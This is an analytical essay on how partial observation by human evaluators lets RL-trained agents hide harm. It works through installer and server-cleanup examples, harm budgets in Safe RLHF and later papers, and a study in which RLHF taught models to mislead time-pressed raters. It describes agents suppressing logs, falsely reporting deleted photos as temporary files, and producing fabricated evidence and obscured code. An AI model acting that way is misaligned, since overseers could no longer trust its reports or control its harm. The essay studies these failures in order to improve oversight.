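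The two installers suggest that the tax varies a great deal. In the NumPy example it is 0.5 out of a possible 3, and the evaluator gets a log that shows every installation. Many people would gladly accept that trade. In the CUDA example the tax is 3.5, mostly from failed installations, and the evaluator learns only that the agent did something it should not have done. The agent does not weigh these tradeoffs, because the true loss from supplying proof affects its score only as far as the evaluator notices it.

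If two runs leave identical logs and one is better, no score based on the log can favour the better one. Somebody might object that this makes the whole result trivial, but it rules out one natural repair, which is to have the evaluator judge the logs by a cleverer rule. In Example D.4 of the paper, two outcomes look alike, though one is much better, and the action that aims at the better one occasionally leads to a third, visible outcome. The best action loses whichever observation the evaluator prefers. If the evaluator prefers the ambiguous observation, training selects the worse of the two lookalikes, because it produces that observation reliably. If the evaluator prefers the visible outcome, training selects that outcome.

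The theorem goes beyond this observation by identifying what must change when judged and true value diverge. An evaluator who can check even some runs in full could estimate both errors and see which is changing.

Emmons suspected that the trade-off extends well beyond RLHF to any process that maximises how good people believe the world to be. Filan added that the agent need not be trying to maximise anything, as long as people pick the system that looks best to them. The proof supports both claims because it uses only the true and judged values of two policies and assumes nothing about how the policies came about.

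Two assumptions limit what the examples cover. First, the log depends only on the state of the computer, never on the agent's own account of its work. Lang and colleagues therefore leave out, for example, a system that manages somebody's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. Second, the evaluator draws every conclusion that the log supports, which is easy when the log has two lines. Emmons told Filan that he had wanted missing observations to also represent facts that people can't work out, such as positions in a chess game that a computer can search and a person can't. A log with thousands of lines might then hide an error from someone who is free to read all of it. He acknowledged that the paper has no precise result for that case.

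## A cleanup agent with a harm budget

In the installer examples, harm lowered a single score. With a harm budget, the agent may use only policies whose judged harm is within the budget, and it picks the one that earns the most reward. Misjudging harm can therefore allow a policy that does too much damage or rule out one that was within the budget.

The derivation and cleanup example that follow are new. The closest published work appears to be Osei (2026), *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. In it, a simulated robot cleans a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin or put a rug over it, and a sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so a rug scores as well as real cleaning. A robot trained on the sensor alone covered two patches and delivered nothing to the bin. Osei then applied a fixed penalty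 of 2 for each patch covered and for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches to the bin. Recorded examples of real cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, also contributed to this result. When an earlier version of the program accidentally overwrote those examples, the robot's performance slid back toward that of the robot trained on the sensor alone.

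Osei also proves that the rise in the sensor's count always equals the patches delivered plus the total cost. If a hard cap keeps the cost at or below $K$, the robot must therefore deliver at least the sensor's gain minus $K$. (The reported totals fit the identity but seem inconsistent with the final readings, since both robots ended at 23 on the same fixed layout, yet one gained 2 and the other 3.) The guarantee needs a cost signal that registers every rug, which an evaluator who sees only a log doesn't have.

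### Two ways for a budget to fail

Write $\hat{J}_C(\pi)$ for a policy's average judged cost, $H(\pi)$ for its concealed harm and $O(\pi)$ for its overstated harm. The identity from the storeroom, solved for true cost, is

$$J_C(\pi) = \hat{J}_C(\pi) + H(\pi) - O(\pi).$$

Suppose training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest reward among those with $\hat{J}_C(\pi) \le d$. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy the evaluator would want, which has the highest reward among those with $J_C(\pi) \le d$.

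If $\hat\pi$ breaks the true budget, it must conceal harm. Its judged cost is at most $d$ and overstated harm is never negative, so

$$H(\hat\pi) \ge J_C(\hat\pi) - \hat{J}_C(\hat\pi) \ge J_C(\hat\pi) - d > 0.$$

The concealed harm is at least as large as the overshoot. Harm is "concealed" here if the estimate misses it, whether or not the agent hid anything. Li and colleagues call it a Type II error when a learned cost wrongly indicates that the agent stayed within a limit.

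If $\hat\pi$ stays within the true budget but earns less than $\pi^*$, then the judged cost of $\pi^*$ must exceed the limit, because training would otherwise have preferred $\pi^*$. Therefore $\hat{J}_C(\pi^*) > d \ge J_C(\pi^*)$, and the identity gives $O(\pi^*) > 0$.

An agent in this position may be overjustifying, as Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 might suggest. But that theorem concerns a single score, and an agent with a harm budget may instead just do less harm than the budget allowed and leave the evaluator as mistaken as before.

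### What hidden harm is worth

Training charges the agent $\lambda$ for each unit of judged cost. Substituting the identity into the training objective shows what the agent gets for its money:

$$J_R - \lambda\,(\hat{J}_C - d) = J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d) + \lambda H - \lambda O.$$

Concealing one unit of harm is worth $\lambda$ units of reward to the agent. If $\lambda = 3$, an agent that gives up 2 units of reward to hide one unit of harm gains 1 on net, and it gains the same amount if it gives up 2 to avoid causing that harm. Correcting one unit of overstated harm is also worth 3.

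Once the judged cost falls below the budget, the multiplier gradually drops to zero, as it did in the storeroom. The agent then gains nothing by hiding more harm or by causing less, whatever the true cost is. A fixed penalty, like the one in the installer examples, keeps rewarding concealment as long as any harm is left to conceal. A budget stops rewarding it once the budget is met, but it is also easier to satisfy by hiding harm instead of reducing it, since the agent only has to hide enough to bring the judged cost below the budget.

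*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses a standard bound on how high the multiplier can settle. If some policy stays inside the budget by a margin $\xi$, the multiplier settles no higher than the difference between the best allowed policy's reward and that policy's reward, divided by $\xi$. Hidden harm is therefore worth little to the agent when it has a fallback that looks clearly harmless and earns almost as much.

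In Liu and colleagues' method, people judge whether individual runs were harmful, and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier based on their verdicts. The convergence proof assumes that the chance of a "harmless" verdict depends on how harmless the run really was. If evaluators saw only part of the record, the same procedure would aim for the policy that is best by judged cost rather than actual cost.

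### Clearing a server

Suppose an agent clears old files from a company's server, with a harm budget of 1 per run. It can work carefully, opening each file before deleting it, and never destroy a file somebody needs. A careful run normally leaves an empty log, but the agent can take extra time to write a record that proves what it checked. It can also work fast, deleting files by age, but then it destroys a needed file in half its runs. If the log records the loss, the harm is 4, because staff can restore the file from a backup. If the agent suppresses the log, nobody knows to restore the file, and the harm is 5.

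The evaluator's suspicion, $p$, is the probability they assign to a file having been destroyed when the log is empty. They therefore judge the harm cost of an empty log to be $5p$.

| What the agent does | Log | Reward | Average true cost | Average judged cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works carefully and quietly | Empty | 6 | 0 | $5p$ |
| Works carefully and proves it | Full record | 5 | 0 | 0 |
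| Works fast and logs everything | Full record | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Works fast and suppresses the log | Empty | 10 | 2.5 | $5p$ |

An evaluator who saw everything would want the agent to work carefully and quietly in half its runs and fast with logging in the other half. This mix earns an average reward of 8 and causes an average harm of 1, which is exactly the budget. Providing proof would waste time, and suppressing the log would add harm without adding reward.

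If the evaluator sees only the log and suspicion is 0.1, an empty log has a judged cost of 0.5. This is well within the budget, so the agent can suppress the log in every run, earning 10 and doing a true harm of 2.5. It could log up to a third of its fast runs and still meet the judged budget, but this would only reduce the true harm to 2.33.

With suspicion at 0.3, an empty log has a judged cost of 1.5, which is 0.5 over the budget, so the agent can't suppress the log in every run. But a run with proof has a judged cost of 0, which is 1 under the budget, so it offsets two suppressed runs. The agent therefore suppresses the log in two thirds of its runs and gives proof in the rest, for a reward of 8.33 and a true harm of 1.67. The records it writes are honest and complete, but they let it hide the other runs without exceeding the budget.

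With suspicion at 0.5, an empty log has a judged cost of 2.5, more than the 2 for fast work with full logging, so the agent no longer gains by suppressing its logs. It logs its fast runs, proves that its careful runs were careful, and splits its runs evenly between the two.

| Suspicion | Reward | Judged cost | Concealed harm | Overstated harm | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (suppressing every time) | 10 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
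| 0.3 | 8.33 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Overstated harm turns up even in the suppressed runs, because half of them destroyed nothing and the evaluator still suspects them a little.

### Why the agent mixes its methods

If the agent had to use one method every time, its best option within the true budget would be careful, quiet work, for a reward of 6. Mixing methods raises the reward to 8, because the budget limits average harm, so careful runs leave room for fast ones. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes it as well known that, with a single limit, some mixture of two fixed policies is always optimal. With more limits, the best mixture needs at most one more policy than there are limits, a classical rule that *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) sharpens.

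At suspicion 0.3, a suppressed run is worth $10 - 1.5\lambda$ to the agent and a run with proof is worth 5, so the agent always suppresses when the multiplier $\lambda$ is below $10/3$ and always gives proof when it is above. The multiplier therefore can't select a mixture directly, and the two-thirds share of suppression comes from how training updates it. A round of suppression exceeds the budget by 0.5 and raises the multiplier by half a step, while a round of proof falls short by 1 and lowers it by a whole step. Training therefore tends toward two rounds of suppression for each round of proof.

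This matters when training stops, because the developer is left with whichever policy the last round produced. That policy either hides everything and does a harm of 2.5 per run, or does no harm and earns 5. The judged cost averaged close to 1 over the whole of training, but neither policy has that cost.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in an example without concealment. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and would like to spend the rest in a third place. The best policy chooses at random at each step, and no fixed multipliers make it the only optimal policy. They make the multipliers inputs to the agent and keep updating them after training, so that the agent keeps switching between policies. They prove that the limits then hold in the long run. In the cleanup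 example, this would hold the judged cost at 1, but somebody would have to judge the runs for as long as the agent was in use, and at suspicion 0.3 the true cost would stay at 1.67.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, partly because developers can't average the policies of a large language model. The penalty applies only while the expected cost is above the threshold, and it can select a mixture of policies. With true costs and a penalty weight of 3, the cleanup agent's score peaks when half its runs are fast. With judged costs, the penalty switches off at the same misleading point as the multiplier does.

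A developer might prefer to cap the judged cost of each run at 1, rather than the average across runs. At a suspicion of 0.1, every suppressed run would pass. Above 0.2, only careful work with proof would pass, so the agent would do no harm but would earn 5 instead of the 6 that careful, quiet work earns. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues against limits on individual responses for a different reason, which is that they make training brittle by forcing it to focus on the worst case.

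### What suspicion buys and what it costs

Suspicion has no effect up to 0.2, because the agent can still suppress every log within its harm budget. When suspicion $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent suppresses logs in a share $1/(5p)$ of its runs, so the reward is $5 + 1/p$ and the true harm is $1/(2p)$. At 0.4, suppression and logging look equally harmful to the evaluator. Just above 0.4, the true harm drops from 1.25 to 1. More suspicion then changes nothing, and the reward stays at 7.5 even if the evaluator is certain that every empty log hides damage.

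Both failures occur together between 1/3 and 0.4. At 0.35, the agent earns 7.86 and causes harm of 1.43, so it exceeds the true harm budget and still earns less than the 8 it could have earned within that budget. An evaluator who gradually becomes warier could pass through this range and reasonably conclude that wariness was only making the agent less useful.

The lasting effect of suspicion is a loss of 0.5 in reward, which the agent gives up to provide proof. This is overjustification, because the evaluator would have overstated the best policy's harm by 1.25 and doesn't overstate the chosen policy's harm at all. No level of suspicion produces the best policy. Its judged cost is $1 + 2.5p$, which is over the budget whenever the evaluator has any doubt, and if the evaluator has no doubt, the agent chooses suppression.

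Good calibration doesn't solve the problem either. As in the CUDA example, an evaluator who learned that the agent's empty logs were innocent would stop suspecting them, and suppression would no longer count against the harm budget.

The other way to earn too little is to be more careful than necessary, which can happen when the agent has fewer options. Suppose it can neither suppress the log nor prove its care, but the evaluator doesn't know this and keeps their suspicion at 0.1. The agent now works fast in only a third of its runs, earning 7.33 with a true harm of 0.67. This isn't overjustification, because the agent's overstated harm is 0.33, more than the best policy's 0.25, and it has shown the evaluator nothing extra.

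At suspicion 0.5, the same restricted agent does much worse, working fast every time and doing a harm of 2. A careful run has a judged cost of 2.5 and a fast, logged run has a judged cost of 2, so no policy meets the budget and the multiplier rises to its maximum. The agent then chooses the policy that looks least harmful, which is to work fast, even though nobody has concealed anything. The evaluators' suspicion helped in the full example because the agent had a way to clear itself of suspicion.

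### Tighter budgets, higher prices and closer inspection

The developer could set a lower budget, but choosing the right one requires knowing how much harm the agent hides. At suspicion 0.3, a suppressed run has a judged cost of 1.5 and a true cost of 2.5, so a judged budget of 0.6 would reduce the true harm to exactly 1, with a reward of 7.

Zaccaria and colleagues face a milder version of this problem, in which the error comes from the agent's short memory. They can lower the limit by the largest error their approximation allows, which keeps the agent within the true limit but loses some reward. In the cleanup example, the largest gap between true and judged cost is 1 per run. Lowering the limit by that much would leave a budget of zero, and the agent would have to give proof every time. A smaller margin would require somebody to see more of what happened.

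A modest penalty for harm can lead to more harm than no penalty. Suppose the developer uses a fixed penalty with no budget, suspicion is 0.3, and suppressing the log takes a tiny amount of effort. With no penalty, the agent works fast and doesn't suppress the log, for a true harm of 2. With almost any penalty below 10/3, it works fast and suppresses the log, for a true harm of 2.5. The agent switches to careful work only when the penalty is above 10/3.

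Economists who study law enforcement reached similar conclusions decades ago. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that when offenders can spend money on not getting caught, the highest possible fine isn't always best. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, modelled a firm that divides its spending between preventing pollution and making its plant hard to inspect. He notes that some firms set up clean but redundant parts of a plant to show inspectors, much as the cleanup agent gives proof in a third of its runs. More frequent inspections or larger fines make both kinds of spending more worthwhile, so actual care can rise or fall. It falls if each further unit spent on hiding cuts the chance of detection by a larger percentage than the one before. More thorough inspections always increase care in the model, because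 Heyes assumes that thoroughness makes hiding less effective. He recommends fewer but more thorough inspections than earlier theory did.

The cleanup example gives some idea of how much inspection is needed. Suppose suspicion stays at 0.1, but staff compare the server with its backup after a random share of the runs that left an empty log, and so learn the true harm in those runs. If they check less than a quarter of these runs, the agent can keep suppressing every time and still meet the budget. If they check 80 per cent, the average judged harm is 2.1 for a suppressed run and 0.1 for a careful, quiet one, and logging becomes better than suppression. The agent then works carefully and quietly in just over half its runs and logs the rest, earning 7.89 with a true harm of 0.95. This is close to the best possible result and requires checking about 42 per cent of all runs.

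## Language models trained under a human-judged harm limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, introduced harm limits to language models. The researchers trained a chat model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm, as judged by people, under a limit. As far as they knew, nobody had combined constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF before. Three later papers keep the limit and add mathematical guarantees, but what those guarantees cover depends on what the human evaluators could see.

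### How annotators labelled harm

Annotators first checked a single question and the model's answer to it against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violations and misinformation about law or safety. They labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked two answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues took this procedure from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset paper by an overlapping team.

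One example question is how to become a serial killer. The first answer is a refusal with a warning about the legal risks, while the second is complete and well structured. The second is more helpful and the first is less harmful, so an annotator who may give only one preference has to decide how much each quality counts. When annotators judged the two qualities separately, they agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

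The researchers also screened the annotators. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed a test that required 90 per cent agreement with the researchers' answer key. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90 per cent of the labels. These checks catch careless annotators but not harms that the text doesn't reveal, because the researchers were reading the same text.

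### The cost model

A language model with its output layer replaced by a single number, called the cost model, learns to predict the harm judgments. Let $y_1$ be the answer that the annotator ranked as more harmful and $y_2$ the other one. Let $s$ be $+1$ for an answer labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)\;-\;\ln\sigma\big(s_1\,C(y_1)\big)\;-\;\ln\sigma\big(s_2\,C(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

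The first term comes from the Bradley-Terry model and is small when the more harmful answer has the higher cost. The other two terms treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer, as Li and colleagues do, and set that answer's cost to 0.

Suppose an annotator labels both answers unsafe, and the model gives them costs of 2 and 1. The three terms are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.31, which total 0.75. If the model lowered both costs by 3, to −1 and −2, the comparison term would stay at 0.31, but the total would rise to 3.75 because both answers would count as safe. The labels therefore fix the zero point of the cost scale, which the comparison term alone cannot do.

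### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every possible answer to have a cost of at most 0. Since this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. They updated the multiplier by the rule

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\hat{J}_C(\pi_k) - d\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and a moving average of the cost model's outputs serves as $\hat{J}_C$. In the second round, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and the multiplier started at 0.5. An average cost of −1, which is 2 above the limit, would have raised the multiplier by 4 per cent, to 0.52. Because the rule changes the logarithm, the multiplier can shrink toward zero but never reach it. It also recovers slowly from a low value. At 0.05, the same overshoot would raise it by only 0.4 per cent, so a model that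 had looked harmless for a long time could become harmful at little cost for a while.

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model derived from the first LLaMA. In each round, annotators labelled answers from the latest model, and the researchers retrained the reward and cost models, then the chat model. From the second round on, the researchers also wrote prompts to provoke harmful answers, because the model already handled most of the existing prompts safely.

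Annotators labelled 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation questions harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. In direct comparisons by human judges, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means judges would prefer the final model about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. The adjustable multiplier also did better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest weights improved one quality to the detriment of the other, and the moderate ones gave smaller improvements than the multiplier.

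The fall to 2.45 per cent is in harm as judged by human evaluators. They read the same kind of text as the people who labelled the training data, so both groups would have counted an answer as safe if its harm didn't show in the text. *BeaverTails* also reports a drop in harm after this kind of training, but measures it with a learned cost model. That is weaker evidence, because the training itself pushes the chat model toward answers that a cost model scores low.

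The machine-learning conference ICLR published *Safe RLHF* in 2024, and several variants followed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates text.

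### A statistical test before release

Safe RLHF trains toward its limit but doesn't promise that the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test for this. They set aside some of the prompts and train on the rest under a stricter limit, so that the model is likely to pass. The cost model then scores the trained model's answers to $m$ of the reserved prompts. If the scores have mean $\bar{C}$ and standard deviation $s$, the test computes an upper bound on the expected cost,

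$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t distribution and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. If $U$ is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the accepted risk is 10 per cent, and 400 answers have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 5. The bound is −0.18, so the model passes. If only 100 answers had the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be +0.15 and the model would fail.

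Theorem 4.2 states that the method has at most a $\delta$ probability of releasing a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit. The printed algorithm compares the bound on the raw cost with zero, which fits the theorem only if the limit is zero. The proof assumes that the test scores are independent and that their average is normally distributed, which is roughly true for large samples. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption can fail, for example when people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

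They trained three models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest, at an accepted 10 per cent risk of exceeding the harm limit, no released model exceeded it. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4 per cent of the time, so this is reasonable evidence that the method keeps to the promised rate, but not that its failure rate is much lower. They also trained LLaMA3.2-3B once at each of five limits. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of the two methods' answers to 100 prompts, and preferred the new method's answers on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

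In the theorem and both experiments on limits, a model counts as safe if the cost model gives its answers a low average score. The theorem holds whatever the annotators saw, because it doesn't involve true harm. If annotators miss a kind of harm, the cost model learns to score it low, and the test certifies that low score with high confidence.

The number is hard to interpret even as a limit on judged harm. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the label terms. Annotators only compare answers to the same question, so the model could add 5 to the cost of every answer to one question and subtract 5 from the cost of every answer to another, and it would fit the comparisons equally well. The loss therefore doesn't fix where 0 lies, and an average cost below 0 doesn't show that annotators would call the answers safe.

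### Asking evaluators in every round

The primal-dual method of Liu and colleagues adjusts its multiplier using people's verdicts on individual runs, without a learned cost model. In every round, $M$ evaluators judge each of several runs, and the algorithm converts the share who call a run harmless into an amount of harm. If 73 per cent do, the Boltzmann formula implies that the run's cost is about 1 below the limit. The algorithm then averages these margins over the runs.

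For the first of their two algorithms, they prove that the average loss of reward and the average excess over the harm limit, taken over $T$ rounds, are both at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + L\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{M}} + \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term shrinks with more training, the second with more evaluators and the third with longer runs. $H$ is the number of steps in a run, and $L$ measures how much a small error in the share of answers changes the inferred harm. The proof requires that the formula linking harm to answers is known and that some policy keeps harm below the limit by some margin. In a simulation with ten states and four actions, going from 16 to 64 evaluators improved the reward, but going to 256 hardly helped.

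This algorithm needs comparisons for every combination of state and action. The second algorithm compares runs of the current policy with runs of a slightly altered copy. It needs fewer comparisons per round but learns more slowly.

Since both guarantees concern an average over rounds, individual policies may still exceed the limit. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy used in training to respect it, including the altered copies. They use the same kind of harmless-or-not judgments as Liu and colleagues, but replace the multiplier with a barrier. With one limit, training maximises

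$$J_R(\pi) + \eta\,\ln\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big).$$

The logarithm falls without bound as the policy approaches the limit, which pushes the policy back. The remaining margin $d - J_C(\pi)$ is unknown, so the algorithm uses a cautious estimate from the evaluators' answers and keeps each update small enough that the margin can't shrink by more than half.

Theorem 4.2 in their paper guarantees that, with high probability, no policy run during training exceeds the limit. The theorem assumes that the developer starts from a policy known to be safe and knows the formula that links harm to answers. It also assumes that behaviour changes smoothly with the parameters, and that near the limit some parameter change always leads back to safety.

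Chen and colleagues compared their method with Liu and colleagues' second algorithm. The results below are for a small simulated task and for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model in which they adjusted only eight parameters.

| Test | Method | Policies over the limit | Worst margin | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated task | Multiplier | 66.6% | −0.12 | 5.23 |
| Simulated task | Barrier | 0% | +0.08 | 4.73 |
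| Language model | Multiplier | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| Language model | Barrier | 0% | +0.03 | 2.74 |

No people took part in these tests. Each of the 300 rounds in the language-model test used 256 simulated evaluators, and each evaluator judged 1,024 single answers for harm and compared 512 pairs for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Human evaluators would have had to give about 157 million judgments in a single training run. In theory, halving the permitted error multiplies the leading term in the required number of judgments by 256. In practice, a method like this would need a model to stand in for the evaluators.

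Chen and colleagues used Safe RLHF's cost model to simulate the evaluators' opinions, and used the same scores as the true harm when they measured the results. The experiment therefore treats annotators' judgments from reading text as the harm itself, so it can't show whether the two differ.

A barrier also changes what an agent gains by hiding harm. The penalty it puts on each unit of judged cost is $\eta$ divided by the remaining margin. In the language-model test, $\eta$ was 0.05, so the penalty rose from about 0.06 at the initial margin of 0.89 to about 0.29 at the final margin of 0.17. A barrier's penalty never falls to zero, whereas the multiplier in the cleanup example did once the judged budget was met. An agent that can hide harm would therefore keep gaining from hiding it, even while the agent looked safe.

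### More labels or a better view

Chen and colleagues' proof shares Liu and colleagues' assumption that verdicts depend on a run's true harm. Written in terms of cost, both papers take the chance that an evaluator calls a run harmless to be

$$P(\text{harmless} \mid \tau) = \sigma\big(d - C(\tau)\big).$$

This probability lets the algorithms convert a share of answers into an amount of harm. Lemma 3.1 of Chen and colleagues assumes independent answers with exactly this probability and shows that the average error in the converted figure shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. Evaluators with a partial view respond to the judged cost $\hat{C}(\tau)$ instead of the actual cost, so adding more evaluators only brings the figure closer to the judged cost.

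The agent that clears a server can have a judged cost far below its true cost. At a suspicion of 0.1, an empty log has a judged cost of 0.5 against a limit of 1, so about 62 per cent of evaluators would call the run harmless. The standard error of that share is 12 percentage points with 16 evaluators and half a point with 10,000. With the larger group, the algorithm can calculate with near certainty that the agent is 0.5 below the limit. But when the agent works fast and suppresses every log, its true average cost is 2.5, 1.5 over the limit.

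*Sampling error* is the difference between the estimate from a limited number of answers and the estimate that unlimited answers would give. *Observation error* is the difference between that second estimate and the true harm. If the sampling error is at most $\varepsilon$ and training keeps the estimated cost within the limit, the identity from the cleanup example gives

$$J_C(\pi) \le d + \varepsilon + H(\pi) - O(\pi).$$

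More answers reduce $\varepsilon$ but don't change the concealed harm $H$ or the overstated harm $O$. None of these methods estimates $H$, so a developer can't use them to work out how far to lower the limit. Chittepu and colleagues' test also has error because its cost model learns from a limited number of labels. More labels would reduce that error, and more test prompts would tighten the bound $U$, but neither would reveal harm that annotators couldn't see.

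The two proofs that use evaluators' answers directly may need changes before they apply to judged cost. Both treat a run's harmlessness as the sum of its steps' scores, but judged cost need not be such a sum, as the NumPy example showed. This isn't a problem for a single chat answer, which can be treated as one step.

### Chat answers and tool use

For many harms in chat, annotators see nearly everything relevant. An insult harms through its words, and the annotator reads all of them. The same is largely true of sexually explicit text and incitement to violence. The main difficulties are that people disagree and that nobody can label every answer, which larger samples and statistical bounds address. The fall from 53 to 2.45 per cent is therefore good evidence that Safe RLHF made the model's text less harmful on this kind of question.

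Some of the 14 categories depend on facts outside the text. An answer about medicine may sound careful but give a dose ten times too high. To recognise a privacy violation, an annotator may need to know whether an address belongs to a real person. Annotators who read the full answer also don't see what a user does with it.

The gap can be much larger when a model acts through tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and it deletes a folder of family photographs, then reports that it has removed old temporary files. Unlike in the installer examples, the agent here writes the evidence by which people judge it. An annotator who sees only the request and the report, as in Safe RLHF, would find no risk in any of the 14 categories. Other annotators would agree, so the label would pass quality control, and the cost model would learn that such reports are harmless. The agent would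 then pass a test of its harm limit on thousands of similar runs.

The algorithms can still be useful for agents, since they work with whatever verdicts they are given. If annotators saw the commands, they would know that the agent had deleted a folder, and a comparison of the disk before and after would show them the photographs lost with it. The same budget and statistical test would then apply to a judged cost much closer to the true one. But the annotators would have to read far more than one question and one answer.

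## Human raters with little time

Showing annotators an agent's commands only helps if they have time to work through them. An evaluator can miss harm because the record leaves it out, or because the record is too long or difficult to check in the time allowed. Extra time can help with a long record but can't supply missing information, which is the problem Lang and colleagues' theorems address. Experiments with language models have since tested both limits, though the best-known experiment did not separate them.

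### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that it is right without making it right more often. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program that had to pass all of the benchmark's tests for a given problem, 34 on average.

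The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers. They could consult the story but had only three minutes per question, and a story of that length takes about 15 minutes to read. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups had access to the evidence but lacked the time to examine it fully. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The story questions have reliable answers because three to five people had worked on each one without a time limit.

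Training used automatic substitutes for the human evaluators. For the story questions, one reward model imitated human verdicts on answers and arguments, and a more general one learned from ChatBotArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, a pilot study found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and people's verdicts.

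| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for nine of the ten programmers and for more than 70 per cent of the readers.

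These figures also show roughly how much of the change was concealed harm. Suppose a wrong output has a cost of 1 and a right one a cost of 0. Concealed harm $H$ is then the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, and overstated harm $O$ is the share that are right but rejected. The error rate $e$ is the sum of the two, and the approval rate $A$ exceeds the correctness rate by $H - O$. If correctness stays level,

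$$\Delta H = \frac{\Delta e + \Delta A}{2}, \qquad \Delta O = \frac{\Delta e - \Delta A}{2}.$$

In programming, concealed harm rose by about 14 percentage points and overstated harm stayed the same. On the stories, concealed harm rose by about 8 points with the general reward model and 11 with the task-specific one. All three results fit deceptive inflation when the reference policy is the model before RLHF. None is good evidence of overjustification, which requires overstated harm to fall. It fell only with the general reward model, by about 1 point, which could be chance with 250 questions.

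### What made the wrong outputs convincing

Before RLHF, the model's arguments often had obvious flaws. It invented evidence unrelated to its answer, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was relevant and sounded authoritative. It also quoted real passages selectively, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up. Its arguments consistently supported one answer, and their logical errors were harder to spot.

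After RLHF, the programs also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, and they were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one pair, the pre-RLHF program passed 58 per cent of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find. The post-RLHF program passed only 27 per cent, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

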